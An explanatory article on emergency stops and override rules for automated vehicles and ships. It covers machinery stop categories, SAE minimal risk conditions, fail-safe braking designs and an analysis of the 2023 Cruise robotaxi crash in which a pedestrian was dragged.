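# Emergency stops and kill switches in autonomous vehicles and ships, and why override rules are hard to specify safely

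## Why a moving vehicle has no simple off state

An emergency stop immediately halts a machine, whatever it is doing. A kill switch disables a machine, from on board or remotely, whether or not the people using it agree. More broadly, an override is any command or control that replaces the machine's decision with another party's or cancels one of its automatic protections. Factories and railways have used such controls for generations. Cars and ships that steer themselves need them too, perhaps more, since there may be nobody at the wheel to notice that something has gone wrong. But a vehicle can cause harm after it loses power or by standing still in the wrong place. Whoever writes an override rule for it therefore has to define "stop" before deciding who may order it.

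### The factory emergency stop

Most people picture an emergency stop as the red button on a factory machine. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets the design rules for this kind of stop. One human action must be enough to trigger it, and it must always be available and override every other operation of the machine. It stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. The designer must also ensure that nobody deciding whether to press the button has to consider the effects. A cleaner who sees a roller catch a colleague's sleeve can press it without knowing anything about the process.

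This only works if the stopped machine is no more dangerous than the running one. In a factory that is usually true. Without power, a press does not close and a conveyor does not drag anyone along. The International Electrotechnical Commission's electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1 (*Safety of machinery*), applies the same principle to the power supply. Its British edition, *EN 60204-1* (2018), requires protection for machines that a drop in voltage could make dangerous, such as switching them off at a preset voltage. If a sudden restart could hurt someone, the machine must also stay off when the voltage returns.

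Cutting the power is only one way of stopping, though, and IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories.

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine) immediately. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, gives an example: the controller cuts the power in the drive units at once.
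- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes and removes it once the machine is still. A lathe that grips its workpiece with an electromagnet would need this kind of stop. If the magnet lost its current at full speed, the workpiece would fly off, and ISO notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop.
- Category 2 stops the machine under control and leaves the power on. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by a sensor manufacturer, its proper use is a change of operating mode, for instance from automatic running to manual set-up, and nobody may use it to answer a danger.

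An emergency stop must therefore be category 0 or category 1, and a risk assessment of the particular machine determines which, according to the clause reproduced in a manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer. So even in a factory, a machine sometimes needs power to come to a stop before that power is cut. ISO's standard also exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### A car, a lift and a ship

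A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres every second. A category 0 stop would cut power to its drive and, if they share the same supply, to its brakes and steering. Without brakes, the car would roll out of gear for well over a kilometre on a flat road. If the brakes work, firm braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car in about ten seconds and 155 metres, but leaves it stationary in a lane where the next driver arrives at 31 metres per second. If that driver first sees the car from 100 metres away, they have a little over three seconds to react and brake or swerve, so nobody could press the stop button "without considering the effects".

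Cutting the power to a lift between floors makes it only partly safe. Electricity normally holds the brake open, so the brake clamps when the current fails and the lift does not fall. But the passengers are then trapped, which is a nuisance if it lasts twenty minutes and could be fatal in a fire. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people.

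A ship is in a worse position than either when it lies off a lee shore, a coast towards which the wind is blowing. Stopping the engine does not stop the ship. If it drifts at two knots and the rocks are one nautical mile away, the crew has half an hour, and an anchor helps only if the water is shallow enough and the bottom holds. The ship needs its engine running to stay clear of the rocks. The 2026 international code for autonomous ships therefore uses fallback states, such as anchoring or holding position, and holding position takes power.

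### Minimal risk manoeuvres and conditions

Road-vehicle engineers have responded by dropping the word "safe" and aiming for the least risky stop available. Their basic terms come from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering society SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, a car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver. At levels 3 and 4, the system works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its maker designed it for. If something goes wrong, a human must be ready to take over at level 3, but a level 4 system has to cope alone.

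A vehicle that has to cope alone performs what SAE calls the fallback, which ends in a minimal risk condition. This is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce, though not eliminate, the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines the minimal risk manoeuvre as the manoeuvre the system uses to reach this condition during the fallback, and classifies such manoeuvres by whether they end in a traffic lane or on the shoulder. Unlike the factory button, which stops a machine as quickly as possible, the manoeuvre aims for the safest achievable stop. The vehicle may break traffic rules on the way, for example by stopping in its lane, and once it has begun the manoeuvre it cannot return to normal driving by itself.

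The least risky response depends on the vehicle, the fault and the road. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range-finder) might stop where it is. SAE's range is wider, from stopping in the current path to driving back to the depot. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) was an early industry attempt to match the type of stop to the state of the road and the vehicle.

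The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks this breadth leaves a gap in the definition of a minimal risk condition. In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he asked whether a car standing in an active traffic lane can be in such a condition. Under SAE's definition, the answer depends partly on what the automated driving system can still do. But if the condition is simply whatever state a given system can reach, Smith argued, then every system always reaches it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would achieve its minimal risk condition by stopping there, and would therefore qualify for level 4. Level 3 would cease to exist, even though its textbook example is a car that stops when the human fails to respond but does not reliably reach the shoulder.

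To fix this, Smith splits the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state that the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including the defects of its automated driving system. The expected minimal risk condition is the state that it should reach given only the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driving system could move the car to the shoulder. They are also the same when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But they differ if a deer smashes the sensors while the shoulder is free. The car can still move, but the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but Smith would still count it as a failure. As a minimum, he proposed that the vehicle must stop outside active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle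 prevents it.

J3016 itself bears him out, I think more than his post spells out.

The note to the definition of "minimal risk condition" lists a stop within the vehicle's current path as one example. In a later passage about passengers who pull an emergency lever, the system either achieves a minimal risk condition, for instance where there is a shoulder, or stops in its path. That wording implies that a stop in the path is not a minimal risk condition, which contradicts the note.

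Smith admits that his proposal has a weakness, because somebody has to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is unclear on which side a brake actuator belongs. SAE can also fairly reply that J3016 is a taxonomy and expressly imposes no requirements, but that defence no longer holds once a regulator bases a duty on the term "minimal risk condition". A rule that a failing driverless car must "reach a minimal risk condition" would, on the loosest reading, require only that it stop somewhere. The wording may change, as ISO's catalogue lists the joint edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

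### Four questions for an override rule

Ordinary users run into the same difficulty when they discuss off switches. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) held two focus groups with 32 people about automated homes, where the talk turned to cars. A participant they call Paul imagined a car that will not start if its driver has been drinking. He said this seems a good idea until somebody is bleeding to death and the only driver has had a couple of beers, so there must be an off switch. John agreed that technology should have one, but asked what form it would take, since nobody would want it to operate while "driving 70 miles an hour down the highway". Claire added that switching off the clever functions might also disable the cruise control or the automatic gearbox, and preferred a sliding scale.

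Twenty of the 32 were staff at the researchers' own university who had come for free pizza, so the study is no guide to public opinion. The exchange is still useful, because Paul and John mean opposite things by the same switch. Paul wants to cancel a protection so that the car will move. John is picturing a switch that disables a car already moving. A rule that merely requires "an off switch" does not choose between them. To be usable, it has to answer four separate questions:

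1. What does the command do?
2. Who may give it?
3. When may the machine refuse?
4. What happens when no command can arrive?

An emergency control may do something very different from what it appears to do. In SAE's example of a car without a steering wheel, a passenger who pulls the emergency lever starts a manoeuvre rather than cutting anything off, and the driving system chooses where to stop. Designers must also decide how much equipment a stop command should affect. ISO normally calls for a factory button to stop the whole machine, but allows it to stop less where halting all the linked machinery would create new hazards. The same choice arises when one command can reach many vehicles.

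In a factory, whoever is nearest may give the stop command. For vehicles, SAE's answer depends on the level of automation. At level 3, the system is expected to hand over driving whenever the person on standby asks for it, because that person may have noticed something the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. At levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer may bar the occupants from taking over the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash. Both positions rest on a guess about whether the person or the system will know more at the critical moment. Police officers, manufacturers and remote operators (people away from the vehicle who can advise, command or disable it) may also have a claim to give orders, and each has different information.

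Vehicles differ most from machines with a red emergency stop button when they refuse a command, because no machine may overrule the button. SAE describes mild forms of refusal, in which the person still gets control in the end. A level 4 car in a tight curve may hand over control only gradually, as the driver's steering shows that he or she is fully back in the task. A car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy first, because a human may be unable to drive safely that close to the car in front. Outright refusal is a much bigger step. It protects people from a mistaken or malicious command, but it relies on the machine's own estimate of the danger, and a machine with damaged sensors is the most likely both to need stopping and to get that estimate wrong.

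### When no command can arrive

The oldest way to handle a lost signal is the dead-man's switch, which stops the machine. A train driver has to keep hold of a handle or keep a pedal down, and if the driver collapses, the train brakes. This suits railways because their signalling keeps the next train away from the stopped one, a protection that motorways lack.

Some level 2 cars, which the driver must supervise at all times, brake to a standstill if the driver shows no sign of paying attention. For higher levels, SAE International describes a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a function of the vehicle rather than of its automated driving system. If the person on standby in a level 3 car ignores a request to take over for long enough, the vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its lane and may turn on its hazard lamps. In SAE's example, the user of a traffic-jam system fails to respond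 after the jam clears, so the car stops in its lane when the traffic around it has already sped up.

The alternative is to design the vehicle to keep driving after a fault until it reaches a safer place to stop. A level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply can switch to a backup, continue at reduced speed if necessary, leave the active lanes and then stop. This requires spare hardware and a driving system that can still detect its surroundings and steer. Another drawback is that if a vehicle keeps going when it loses its signal, nobody can stop it through the broken link.

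A rough calculation shows why the factory and the motorway need different designs. Let *p* be the probability that a lost signal means the machine can no longer operate properly, *H* the extra harm expected if it carries on in that state, and *S* the harm expected from stopping it where it is. Stopping at once is better when *pH* is greater than *S*. For a factory machine, *S* is close to zero, so even a very small *p* justifies a stop. In the fast lane, *S* is large and changes from second to second with the traffic, while the lost signal may only be a gap in radio coverage. Designers can make only crude estimates of these quantities, but a rule that always stops the machine amounts to setting *S* to zero everywhere.

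The two designs can also work in layers. In SAE's scheme, a level 4 car first tries to keep driving until it reaches a minimal risk condition. If a rare catastrophe disables the driving system, for example because the backup power fails after the main supply, a separate vehicle function may still stop the car where it is. The car may have no electricity by then, so the brakes need another source of force.

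## A brake that works after total electrical failure

Hydraulic pressure stored in the car before a failure can supply the braking force. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, which Beyerer, Doll and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2019, describes a prototype brake from Karlsruhe that needs no electricity once the failure has happened. They designed it for common-cause failures, in which one event disables all the backups together. For example, a lightning strike or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse may destroy both the main computer and its backup. The brake cannot help with mechanical damage such as a broken wheel.

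### Hard and gentle braking

Beyerer and colleagues accept that when a car loses all electrical power, braking as hard as possible is usually right in slow city traffic on a dry road, but not everywhere.

A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), braking at 9 m/s² takes about 15 m and a little under two seconds, while braking at 3 m/s² takes about 46 m and five and a half seconds. Harder braking is safer if a queue, a junction or a pedestrian lies within those 46 m, but gentler braking is safer if the road ahead is clear and somebody is close behind. A driver following 15 m back at the same speed, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, covers 25 m before braking. If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s², that driver has about 5 m left, which is too short for any car to stop in. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver has 36 m and needs to brake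 at only about 4 m/s². The driver may also react late, because a car without electricity shows no brake lights.

Gentle braking is also safer on wet roads. Tyres can slow a car at about 9 m/s² at most on dry asphalt, and at less on wet, and a car without power has no working anti-lock system to stop its wheels from sliding.

### Setting the brake in advance

Any fixed braking force will therefore be wrong some of the time, and after the failure no system on board can choose a better one. In the Karlsruhe design, a planning computer chooses the force beforehand, while the electronics still work. It uses the automated driving system's existing predictions of the surrounding traffic to calculate how hard the car should brake if everything failed within the next interval, which lasts at most 250 milliseconds. It then sets a regulating valve to match. The brakes stay off, and if nothing fails,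 the computer plans again for the next interval.

A release valve holds back the pressurised fluid as long as it receives a "watchdog" signal from the electronics. When the signal stops, the release valve opens and fluid flows through the regulating valve to the brakes. The regulating valve has also lost power, so it stays at its last opening, and the car brakes at the resulting constant pressure until it stops.

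This works like a train driver's dead-man's switch, but with adjustable braking force. It has the same weakness, because a broken watchdog wire would stop a car that was otherwise working.

*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle with the same trigger but a different way of stopping. The vehicle's watchdog commands all the drive modules to stop safely if an important message does not arrive in time, and each module stops by itself if it no longer receives commands. The modules need power to stop this way. An independent backup layer removes the drive torque, much like a category 0 stop in a factory. A person can trigger this layer by radio or with a switch on the vehicle.

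The Karlsruhe planner also has to predict the car's path after the failure. If nothing held the steering wheel, it would drift back towards the centre at a rate that depends on the forces on the front wheels. Those forces vary with braking, so each braking force would produce a different path. Beyerer and colleagues assume a lock that holds the wheel at its current angle but is weak enough for a person on board to turn it. The car then follows an arc of known curvature, and the planner only has to calculate how far along the arc it should stop.

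Holding the steering angle can require harder braking near a bend. In one of their simulations, a car is about to join a motorway with its wheel still nearly straight. A long stop would take it out of its lane, so the planner sets the valve to brake hard. Once the car is turning, its path follows the road and the planner can set a gentler stop.

### An unknown moment of failure

The planner cannot predict when the electronics will fail in the next interval, or whether they will fail at all. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024), a 2020 conference paper, works out the mathematics. Because the brake acts only if there is a failure, the planner can assume that one will occur within the interval, which avoids the difficult task of estimating how often cars fail. It treats the failure as equally likely at every moment in the interval.

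Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* and fails *t* seconds into the interval, with the valve set to a deceleration *a*. Measured from where the car was when the interval began, it stops at a distance of

*s* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 60 km/h, a car covers about 4 m in 250 milliseconds. If the valve holds deceleration steady at 9 m/s², the car could stop anywhere between 15 and 20 m ahead.

The spread is much wider if the valve is moving when the power fails. Beyerer and colleagues expect a change of setting to take about 50 milliseconds. Duerr and colleagues allow 80 milliseconds for the full range from 1 to 9 m/s², in which case 32% of failures would happen while the valve is moving. The valve then freezes, and the car brakes with a force the planner did not set. At the speed Duerr and colleagues assume, tightening the valve from 3 to 9 m/s² takes 60 milliseconds. A car that fails at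 the start of that change stops after 46 m, one that fails halfway through stops after about 24 m, and one that fails at the end stops after about 16 m.

So there is no single stop to plan, only a family of possible ones. For each candidate setting, the planner adds up the predicted risk along every stop that could result, looking ten seconds ahead, and averages over the moment of failure. It then picks the setting with the lowest average:

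*a*\* = arg min (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*, *a*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *T* is the length of the interval, *a*(*t*) is the valve's position at time *t* as it moves to the candidate setting, and *P* is the total risk of a stop that begins then. Evaluating each stop separately would be slow, so Duerr and colleagues rearranged the sum so that one set of running totals works for every candidate, which cut the computing time to about an eighth. The planner of Beyerer and colleagues takes around 30 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer.

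### Stopping on the rails

Averaging causes a problem at a railway crossing. The planner can heavily penalize stopping on the crossing even when no train is in sight, so the best plan is to stop before the tracks until the car gets too close, and then to stop beyond them. To move from the first setting to the second, the valve has to pass through all the settings that would stop the car on the rails.

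Suppose a 5 m long car is travelling at 60 km/h with its nose 17 m from a rail crossing that is 5 m wide. Braking at 9 m/s² stops it just short of the tracks. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 35 m and stops it well clear on the far side. Anything between about 8.2 and 5.1 m/s² leaves part of the car on the crossing. Within a tenth of a second the car will be too close to stop short, so the valve must move now. The change from 9 to 4 m/s² takes 50 milliseconds, and for about 30 of them, or 12% of a 250-millisecond interval, an electrical failure would leave the car on the crossing. Any final setting that stops the car beyond the tracks carries this risk, because the valve must pass through the same range to reach it.

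Beyerer and colleagues solve this with a switch valve that connects the stored pressure directly to the brakes at full force while the regulating valve moves, and switches back to the regulating valve only once it is in position. If the car fails during the change, it makes a full stop before the tracks. The planner has to look far enough ahead to detect an upcoming change, which raises its computing time to about 120 milliseconds, still fast enough for eight plans a second. Duerr and colleagues describe a simpler layout with no switch valve. They report that its planner, which considers one interval at a time, chooses harder and harder braking as the car nears the crossing, until only the bad transition is left.

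The same method worked when Beyerer and colleagues simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic. A gentle stop would have left the car in the path of an oncoming vehicle, so the system switched to full braking while the valve moved. One step later, the planner found a stop on the far side of both opposing lanes, and the system again used full braking while the valve changed position.

### What the tests found

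The team ran physical tests to measure how well a car's stopping point can be predicted once nothing is correcting its course. If it could hardly be predicted at all, careful planning would gain little over simply braking hard.

To measure sideways error, the researchers drove an electric Golf without the prototype brake. In 50 runs in a tight turn at up to 30 km/h, with the steering wheel turned 180 degrees, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position reached 1.7 m. In 36 straight stops from up to 80 km/h on an uneven fairground surface, it was just under 1 m after 90 m. They conclude that the car stays inside a 3.5 m motorway lane for stops of up to 80 m, but this allows for only one standard deviation of error, which is a lenient test. If the errors follow a bell curve and the car is 1.8 m wide, about one in four 80 m stops would put a wheel over the line.

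The team tested the prototype brake itself in a second Golf, stopping the car about 70 times from roughly 30, 50 and 70 km/h at three valve settings. The anti-lock and stability systems were switched off, as they would be in a real failure. Even on a good road surface, stopping positions for the same speed and setting varied by up to 5.3 m. In the railway example, the car had less than 2 m to spare before the tracks, so that much variation could put it on them. The planner can allow for such errors, but then it has to give up much sooner on stopping before the tracks.

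The team tested the planner in simulations of a motorway entry and an urban left turn, drawing the moments of failure at random and basing the errors on the test drives. The planner chose gentle stops when the road was clear and kept the car out of the dangerous areas. The team gives no figure for lives saved or crashes prevented, because it had no realistic model of how other drivers would react. It calls the work a proof of concept, which is fair because it tested the planner and the hydraulics separately and had not yet built the steering lock on which the predictions depend.

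### Straight, in-lane and road-shoulder stops

Most failures leave more of the car working than a lightning strike does, so the car can stop in a better place. ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. The British Standards Institution (BSI) defines the straight stop on its project page as one that controls only the car's speed, not its steering. An in-lane stop also steers to keep the car in its lane. The road-shoulder stop, type 3, belongs to a second part of the standard, which ISO lists as a committee draft. BSI mentions five types in all.

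The right-hand column of this table follows from what each manoeuvre has to do.

| Manoeuvre | Where the car ends up | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Wherever braking ends, possibly across a lane line on a bend | Brakes |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | In the lane it was already using | Brakes, steering and some means of finding the lane's edges |
| Road-shoulder stop (type 3) | Outside the traffic lanes | All of the above, a view ahead, beside and behind, knowledge of where the shoulder is, and usually drive power |

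Under ISO's definition, a car can locate its lane's edges from crash barriers, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map as well as from painted lines, so a car that has lost a camera may still manage an in-lane stop. Each better stop needs everything the simpler one needs and something more, so a fault can rule out stopping on the shoulder while leaving a straight stop possible, but not the reverse. The better stops also take longer, which gives a spreading fault more time to reach the parts they depend on. The shoulder matters most on a motorway, where the car has to see furthest behind it before changing lanes.

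The standard lets a vehicle change from one type to another during the manoeuvre. It does not specify how the vehicle should detect a failure or decide to begin the manoeuvre because, according to ISO, the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the causes. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard's requirements for stopping in lane with a car that is poor at detecting its own faults.

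The Karlsruhe brake falls outside the classification because it takes over after the automated driving system has stopped working. It works like a straight stop, except that the vehicle follows a curve.

Another approach is to prevent the total failure. Fraunhofer's *A new electronic module safeguards self driving vehicles* warns that a drop in voltage can disable both the braking and steering in a conventional car. The module it describes keeps part of the electrical system running, so the car has time to reach the emergency lane or a car park. This only helps if the module and the part it protects still work after the initial fault.

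### Ackermann's safe halt

A car may also lose its ability to see or plan while its brakes and steering still work. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Darmstadt, describes a fallback for this case. Ackermann designed it as part of UNICARagil, a German project that built four driverless prototypes.

Like the Karlsruhe brake, safe halt relies on a plan made before the failure. The main planner continually produces an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along it, and the car stores the latest version. If the main system fails, safe halt follows that path. These maximum speeds make the car brake quickly to a creep, move out of the traffic at that pace and then stop gently, so it loses most of its kinetic energy before it starts leaving the traffic. The creep speed is a compromise,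 because a faster car has more energy in a crash but one that is too slow becomes an obstacle that drivers behind do not expect.

A stored path can go out of date if someone steps onto it. Ackermann therefore gave safe halt separate sensors that only watch the path. Other designs he reviews lack these extra sensors. Some rely on the main sensors, and others assume the worst about how the road users the car last saw will move. That assumption grows more pessimistic every second, so it suits short stops better than a long drive to the shoulder. Safe halt can keep driving, but it can only slow down or stop for an obstacle, not steer around it. A lorry parked on the chosen path would leave the car waiting behind it, perhaps still in traffic.

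Ackermann tested the system at walking pace on a test site, over a path of about 30 m blocked by a dummy shaped like the rear of a car. The prototype stopped at a distance, waited until the team pulled the dummy aside, and then drove on to its stopping place. Each run started from a standstill with safe halt already in control, so none tested the handover from a failing main system at speed. The signals to warn other road users were also missing. The results support the logic of the design more than its performance in traffic, and Ackermann says that public-road trials should follow.

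Ackermann also states that safe halt cannot work after a total electrical failure, because it only supplies a path and the car needs working controls to follow it. He cites the Karlsruhe brake as a design that can. The two would fit together well, since safe halt could stop a car that can no longer sense its surroundings, and the brake's stored hydraulic pressure could stop one that has lost all electrical power. A 2022 draft EU rule that he quotes leaves room for both. Under it, automated vehicles should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² in a minimal risk manoeuvre, but may brake harder after a severe failure.

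### Choosing where to stop

When a vehicle has several places to stop, it has to weigh the danger of reaching each one against the danger of standing there. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, a 2026 study from Valencia by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, takes up a 2024 BSI proposal to treat the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final state as one "minimal risk event". The proposal ranks stopping places from least to most risky: a designated parking area, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and a stop that blocks the traffic lane. Weather, traffic, road layout, passengers and cargo can all change the risk of a given place.

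The risks of stopping in the lane and of driving on to a refuge both grow with time. A car that stands for half an hour in a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour depends on about 500 drivers noticing it. If it instead creeps along the shoulder at 30 km/h, the highest speed García and colleagues assume for a damaged vehicle looking for a refuge, it relies on its remaining sensors for two minutes per kilometre.

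García and colleagues propose shortening that trip by adding refuge lanes beside the hard shoulder, with room for several vehicles, and larger "safe harbours" on unused land at interchanges. The harbours would be better protected but further apart. To size the refuge lanes, they had the owners of three ordinary cars pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. A car with damaged sensors would probably manage this less well than drivers who can see fully. They also point out that a car may have to move again if the weather worsens, which raises the question of who may let it restart.

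The ranking is reliable only if the car correctly detects what is around and beneath it. The roadside is normally a better place to stop than the traffic lane, but in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

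## The 2023 Cruise pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, one of them hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). It had no passengers, and nobody was supervising it continuously.

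Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told its regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in a technical annex. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. But Koopman (2024), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, relies on Exponent's timings for a much harsher account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

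### The crash second by second

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. Both set off when the light turned green. In the table, time zero is when the robotaxi hit the woman. The first two speeds are Koopman's approximate readings from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
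| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic soon blocks her way | 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.55 m from the point where it will hit her | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
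| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | It registers a fault in its wheels and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact depends on when it should have detected the danger. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. No human driver reacts that fast, and the robotaxi began braking about half a second later. Exponent also writes that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, by which a car that started braking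 2.9 seconds before the impact would have stopped more than 15 m short of her.

Koopman's account starts even earlier, with the robotaxi gaining about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

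### Why the car drove on

Cruise designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The response depended on what the car had hit, where on its body the impact came and how severe it seemed.

The system first had to classify what it had hit, either as a vehicle or other large object, or as a person or other small object. It put anything it could not identify in the group with people. This cautious rule worked, because the software still responded as if it had hit a person even though it had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact.

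The system then estimated where the impact was from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the collision, a sensible method as long as the tracking is good. But the woman was lying low and close to the bumper, where the lidar sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this supposed side impact it made an "outermost lane stop", which means moving to the edge of the road. That rule is also reasonable, because a car that has only been scraped can usually still drive, and another vehicle may hit it if it stays in the lane. Smith's proposed rule about stopping outside active lanes would also have favored pulling over. Koopman suspects that Cruise also wanted to avoid more criticism of its cars for blocking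 San Francisco's streets.

Even then, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane, with a cycle lane between it and the kerb. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. Cruise had programmed its cars to search for up to 100 feet (30 m).

The car covered only a fifth of that distance because of another misreading. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the wheels began to turn at different speeds. According to Luu's *cruise report*, a set of notes on the Quinn Emanuel investigation, the car misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. It then entered a degraded state, one of five levels Cruise used to rank how well a damaged car could still drive. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of this state calls for slowing gradually,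 which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

The car left a safe position because of two errors in its information and stopped again because of a third. Correcting either of the first two would probably have kept it stationary. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the ordinary sense, since the system followed its rules using the information it had.

The rules themselves still had a gap. The car hit what its software took to be a person and then lost track of that person, but nothing required it to find them again before driving off. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or following them. Koopman argues that after a crash, a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be under it. Exponent comes close to agreeing, because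 it accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What a remote operator could have done

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, far too short for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who were contractors in Arizona, joined only after the car contacted them. According to Koopman, they connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. One operator later described seeing the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. But in a message that Luu quotes, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to resolve the conflict, because one declined and the other did not reply.

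Even on Koopman's timeline, an operator could have done very little. Exponent assumes that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. An operator who connected at five seconds and took as long to react would have sent a stop command at seven or eight seconds. By then the car was slowing, and it came to rest a second or two later. The video also seems to have reached Arizona with a slight delay.

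An operator could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for permission to move. Koopman thinks it should have waited, even if that held up traffic. Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, told federal regulators the day after the crash that remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian. But an operator might have approved the pull-over anyway, thinking the collision was minor. According to Quinn Emanuel's account, remote assistance described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team first gave it the lower of two severity ratings. Operator approval would be a more reliable check if the operator had to answer a specific question, such as where the person is now, with the relevant camera view already on the screen.

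The first clear order to keep the car still came from city emergency crews, who reached it about eight minutes after the impact. Through the car's communication system, they repeatedly told the Arizona staff to disable it and make sure it would not move. A bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did. He also thinks Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early. A driver on board could have stopped the car from moving off, and might have slowed down before the first impact.

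### The recall and the regulators

Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide on 26 October. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a week later, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week could have one every 10 to 100 weeks.

The recall applied to 950 driverless systems. Cruise changed the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said that a car with the new version would have stayed still on 2 October. It did not explain whether the update locates impacts more accurately or keeps the car still when the location of an impact is uncertain. More accurate location would correct this particular mistake, but staying still when uncertain would also protect against undiscovered tracking errors.

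NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had already opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, in response to two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the reasons included its failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

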